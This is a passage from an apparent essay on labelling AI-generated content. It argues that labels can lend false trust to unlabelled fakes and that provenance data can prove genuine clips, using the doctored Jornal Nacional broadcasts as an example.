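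Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If people get used to seeing a notice on AI content, they may trust a video without one. It could still be an AI fake, or a fake made with ordinary editing, which is what Sartori thought the *Jornal Nacional* clips were. Rocha's advice to be suspicious of everything partly addresses this, but the working group warns that politicians can dismiss real scandals as deepfakes. Provenance data would help more here, because a broadcaster could use it to show that a genuine clip was its own.

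*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which AI produces a whole setting of invented people, evidence and conversations that support one another. Labels on individual files would not reveal the scheme unless its makers cooperated, and institutions such as courts and newsrooms would have to do the checking. Sometimes checking is easy, as with the doctored *Jornal Nacional* clips, which people could compare with the original broadcast without needing a label or a detector.
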